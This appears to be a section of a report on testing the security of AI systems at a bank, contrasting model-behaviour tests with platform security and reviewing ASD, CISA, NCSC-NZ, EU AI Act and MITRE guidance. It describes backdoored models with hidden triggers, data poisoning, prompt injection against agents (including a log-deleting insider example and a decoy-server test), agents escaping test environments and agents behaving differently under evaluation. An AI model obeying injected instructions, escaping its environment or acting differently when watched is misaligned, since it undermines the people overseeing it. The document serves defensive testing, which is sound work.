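Some attacks start on the platform and do their damage through the model. If someone overwrites the approved fraud model, the earlier test result no longer applies. Testing again would probably expose a crude replacement, but it could miss a backdoor. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in several other countries, describes a backdoored model as one that performs normally until a hidden trigger activates it. The trigger might be a payment of exactly 413.27, which the bank's test data might not include.

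Comparing hashes would reveal the replacement without anyone having to guess the trigger. But it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the bank approved it, perhaps because someone had poisoned the training data. NCSC-NZ notes a similar limit for datasets: a hash or digital signature can confirm that a copy matches the publisher's version but can't detect changes made before publication. The bank therefore needs to test the model's behaviour before approving it, then compare hashes to confirm that the same model is in production.

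False traces, like those outsiders could add to MLflow, cause a different problem because they change the evidence but not the model. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists testing as one of the stages when AI data needs protection.

The Kubeflow system may have a similar weakness because it stores the baseline accuracy in the same place as the model. The insider in the experiment only copies the model, but one who could also write to that storage could lower the baseline, and retraining might never start.

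Model tests don't measure the platform's security, but an insecure platform can invalidate their results. It therefore makes sense for the bank to fix the platform's access controls before it relies on stored test results. It can also store the results where only the test program can change them, and check them by rerunning a random sample of the prompts on an isolated machine.

### Agents that run commands

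A prompt injection attack enters through the model and does its damage on the platform. The intruders on Wiz's honeypots apparently used prompts to make agents run commands, and encoded the commands so that a simple filter wouldn't recognise them. An agent can also cause damage when no outsider is directing it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and reached other systems.

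A model test can estimate how often an agent obeys malicious instructions. If the bank's agent obeys 2% of them, an attacker who sends 100 has about an 87% chance that at least one will work, assuming each attempt is independent. The effect of a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions, which the model test doesn't measure.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in four other countries, gives an example. A company lets an agent install updates on its devices and gives it broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the group allowed to delete logs.

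Training the agent to refuse such requests would help, but removing its permission to change logs would work even when it fails to refuse. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping agents in environments from which they can't write to logs. It also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluations, which is another reason not to rely only on a good test score.

The bank can test its agent in two steps. First, a tester hides a harmless instruction in a document the agent will read, telling it to contact a decoy server. The tester records whether the agent tried to make contact and whether the network blocked it. Second, the tester runs the same command from the agent's account without using the model. If the decoy receives a request in the second step, the platform has failed, even if the agent refused the instruction every time.

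### Is this just ordinary IT security?

A security manager might object that none of this needs special tests. ASD's ACSC gives some support to this view by advising organisations to deal with AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that run on software, hardware and networks. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, who broke out of containers on two AI hosting services, similarly conclude that "AI security is infrastructure security".

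The objection is mostly right about the platform. Missing logins, path traversal and forged requests are old problems. The bank's existing security team is the right group to test MLflow for them, and the bank doesn't need a separate AI security department to do it.

That team can use ordinary methods, but it needs to know the products. Otherwise, it may treat model files as harmless data and judge Ray's security by its version number.

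No software update or firewall rule would have made the digit model classify the altered images correctly. The guidance from ASD's ACSC covers both platform security and agent behaviour. An appendix lists ordinary precautions to take before using agents, such as strong authentication, minimal permissions and credentials that expire when a job ends. The main text separately recommends red teaming the agent to find loopholes and unintended behaviour.

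### The gap between two teams

Separate tests can both pass and still leave the system open to attack if each team assumes that the other has dealt with a problem. The bank's platform engineers might give an agent broad access because the data scientists report that it refuses malicious instructions. The data scientists might accept a 2% failure rate because they think the platform blocks dangerous commands.

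ASD's ACSC considers it insufficient to analyse components one at a time, because many risks come from how they interact. In one example, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments through the agent. The audit logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account. Separate tests of the tool and the agent might have found only a minor flaw in the tool.

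This is a good reason to plan the tests together, but neither can replace the other. The bank can reduce the gap by having each team assume the other's protection has failed. The platform engineers test what the agent's account could do if the agent obeyed every instruction, and the data scientists test how the agent behaves when a tool returns malicious text. One person should be responsible for the whole service, including the decoy test, which involves both teams.

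ASD's ACSC recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis for more complex systems. This method examines a system as a whole, including the people who operate it. The bank probably doesn't need it for a fraud model that only returns a score, but it could be worthwhile for an agent that can freeze accounts.

The teams also need to work together when something goes wrong. If the fraud model suddenly starts missing fraud, the data scientists may suspect that customers' behaviour has changed and spend weeks retraining the model. Before they start, the platform engineers could check the model's hash to see whether it has been replaced.

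### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes testing model behaviour and securing the platform separate duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities and reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to evaluate each of these models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. They have also had to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties don't apply to a bank that only sends requests to such a model through a gateway.

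Recital 115, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, suggests protecting model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. It also lists the circumvention of safety measures as a cybersecurity threat, alongside theft and unauthorised access. Users can sometimes circumvent a model's safety measures with a cleverly worded prompt, so a provider can't leave all of its cybersecurity duty to the people who run the servers.

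The division is less clear for "high-risk" systems, which must meet Article 15's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity paragraph covers outsiders who exploit system vulnerabilities, which would include many of the flaws in MLflow and Ray, but also poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Recital 76 also mentions attacks on the underlying infrastructure, data and models. A company that left these requirements to its network security team alone would probably miss the attacks on the model.

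The Act also separates robustness from cybersecurity differently than researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds legal problems and shortcomings in both articles. According to the paper, robustness in machine-learning research covers unintended changes in a model's outputs, whether an attacker or an ordinary change in the data causes them. A researcher would therefore call the altered digits a robustness problem, but Article 15 lists such inputs under cybersecurity.

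Some high-risk AI systems also fall under the EU's general security law for digital products. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, their makers can show that these systems meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the other law, but the systems must still meet the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements. The security assessment should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so a scan of the servers would not be enough.

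The bank's fraud model is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A model that scores loan applicants would be on the list. The bank has time to prepare, because Article 15 will not apply to listed uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, that introduced these dates.

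The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems was out by October 2026, and it concerned quality management. The scope of the draft cybersecurity standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, closely follows Article 15 and covers poisoned data and misleading inputs. Until the final version appears, companies have to decide for themselves which tests would satisfy the article.

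### Guidance from CISA, NIST and MITRE

In the United States, CISA's patching deadlines concern known software vulnerabilities, so they don't help a bank decide how often its fraud model may be wrong. CISA (2026) also released guidance on agents, written with ASD's ACSC and other partners, that covers both the platform and the agent's behaviour. The guidance is advisory and sets no pass mark for either. Its most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out much of what a bank might want an agent to do.

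The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most recently in 2025. NCSC-NZ uses it to classify the risks in its own guidance. The taxonomy covers both malicious code in a saved model and inputs that evade a model, even though they need different tests. It doesn't cover biased or poor-quality data, because that isn't an intentional attack. A bank could therefore test its model against every attack in the taxonomy and still miss that the model treats honest customers badly.

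The taxonomy also doesn't cover all of platform security. NCSC-NZ limits its guidance to risks unique to AI and refers readers elsewhere for general security. A team that used only the AI guidance might check its model files carefully but leave the server that stores them without a login.

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the official CVE records, catalogues attackers' methods in ATT&CK, which covers computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) argue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models are still essential but miss some of the ways attackers can target AI. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) includes a category for gaining access to a model, which an attacker could do through the model's public interface or by breaking into the platform.

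The two catalogues now overlap. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, added methods that target or use AI. The bank's security team can therefore find some AI attacks in ATT&CK, which it probably already uses, but would still need ATLAS for a fuller list. Neither catalogue can replace a test, since a list of attackers' methods doesn't show which ones would work against the bank.
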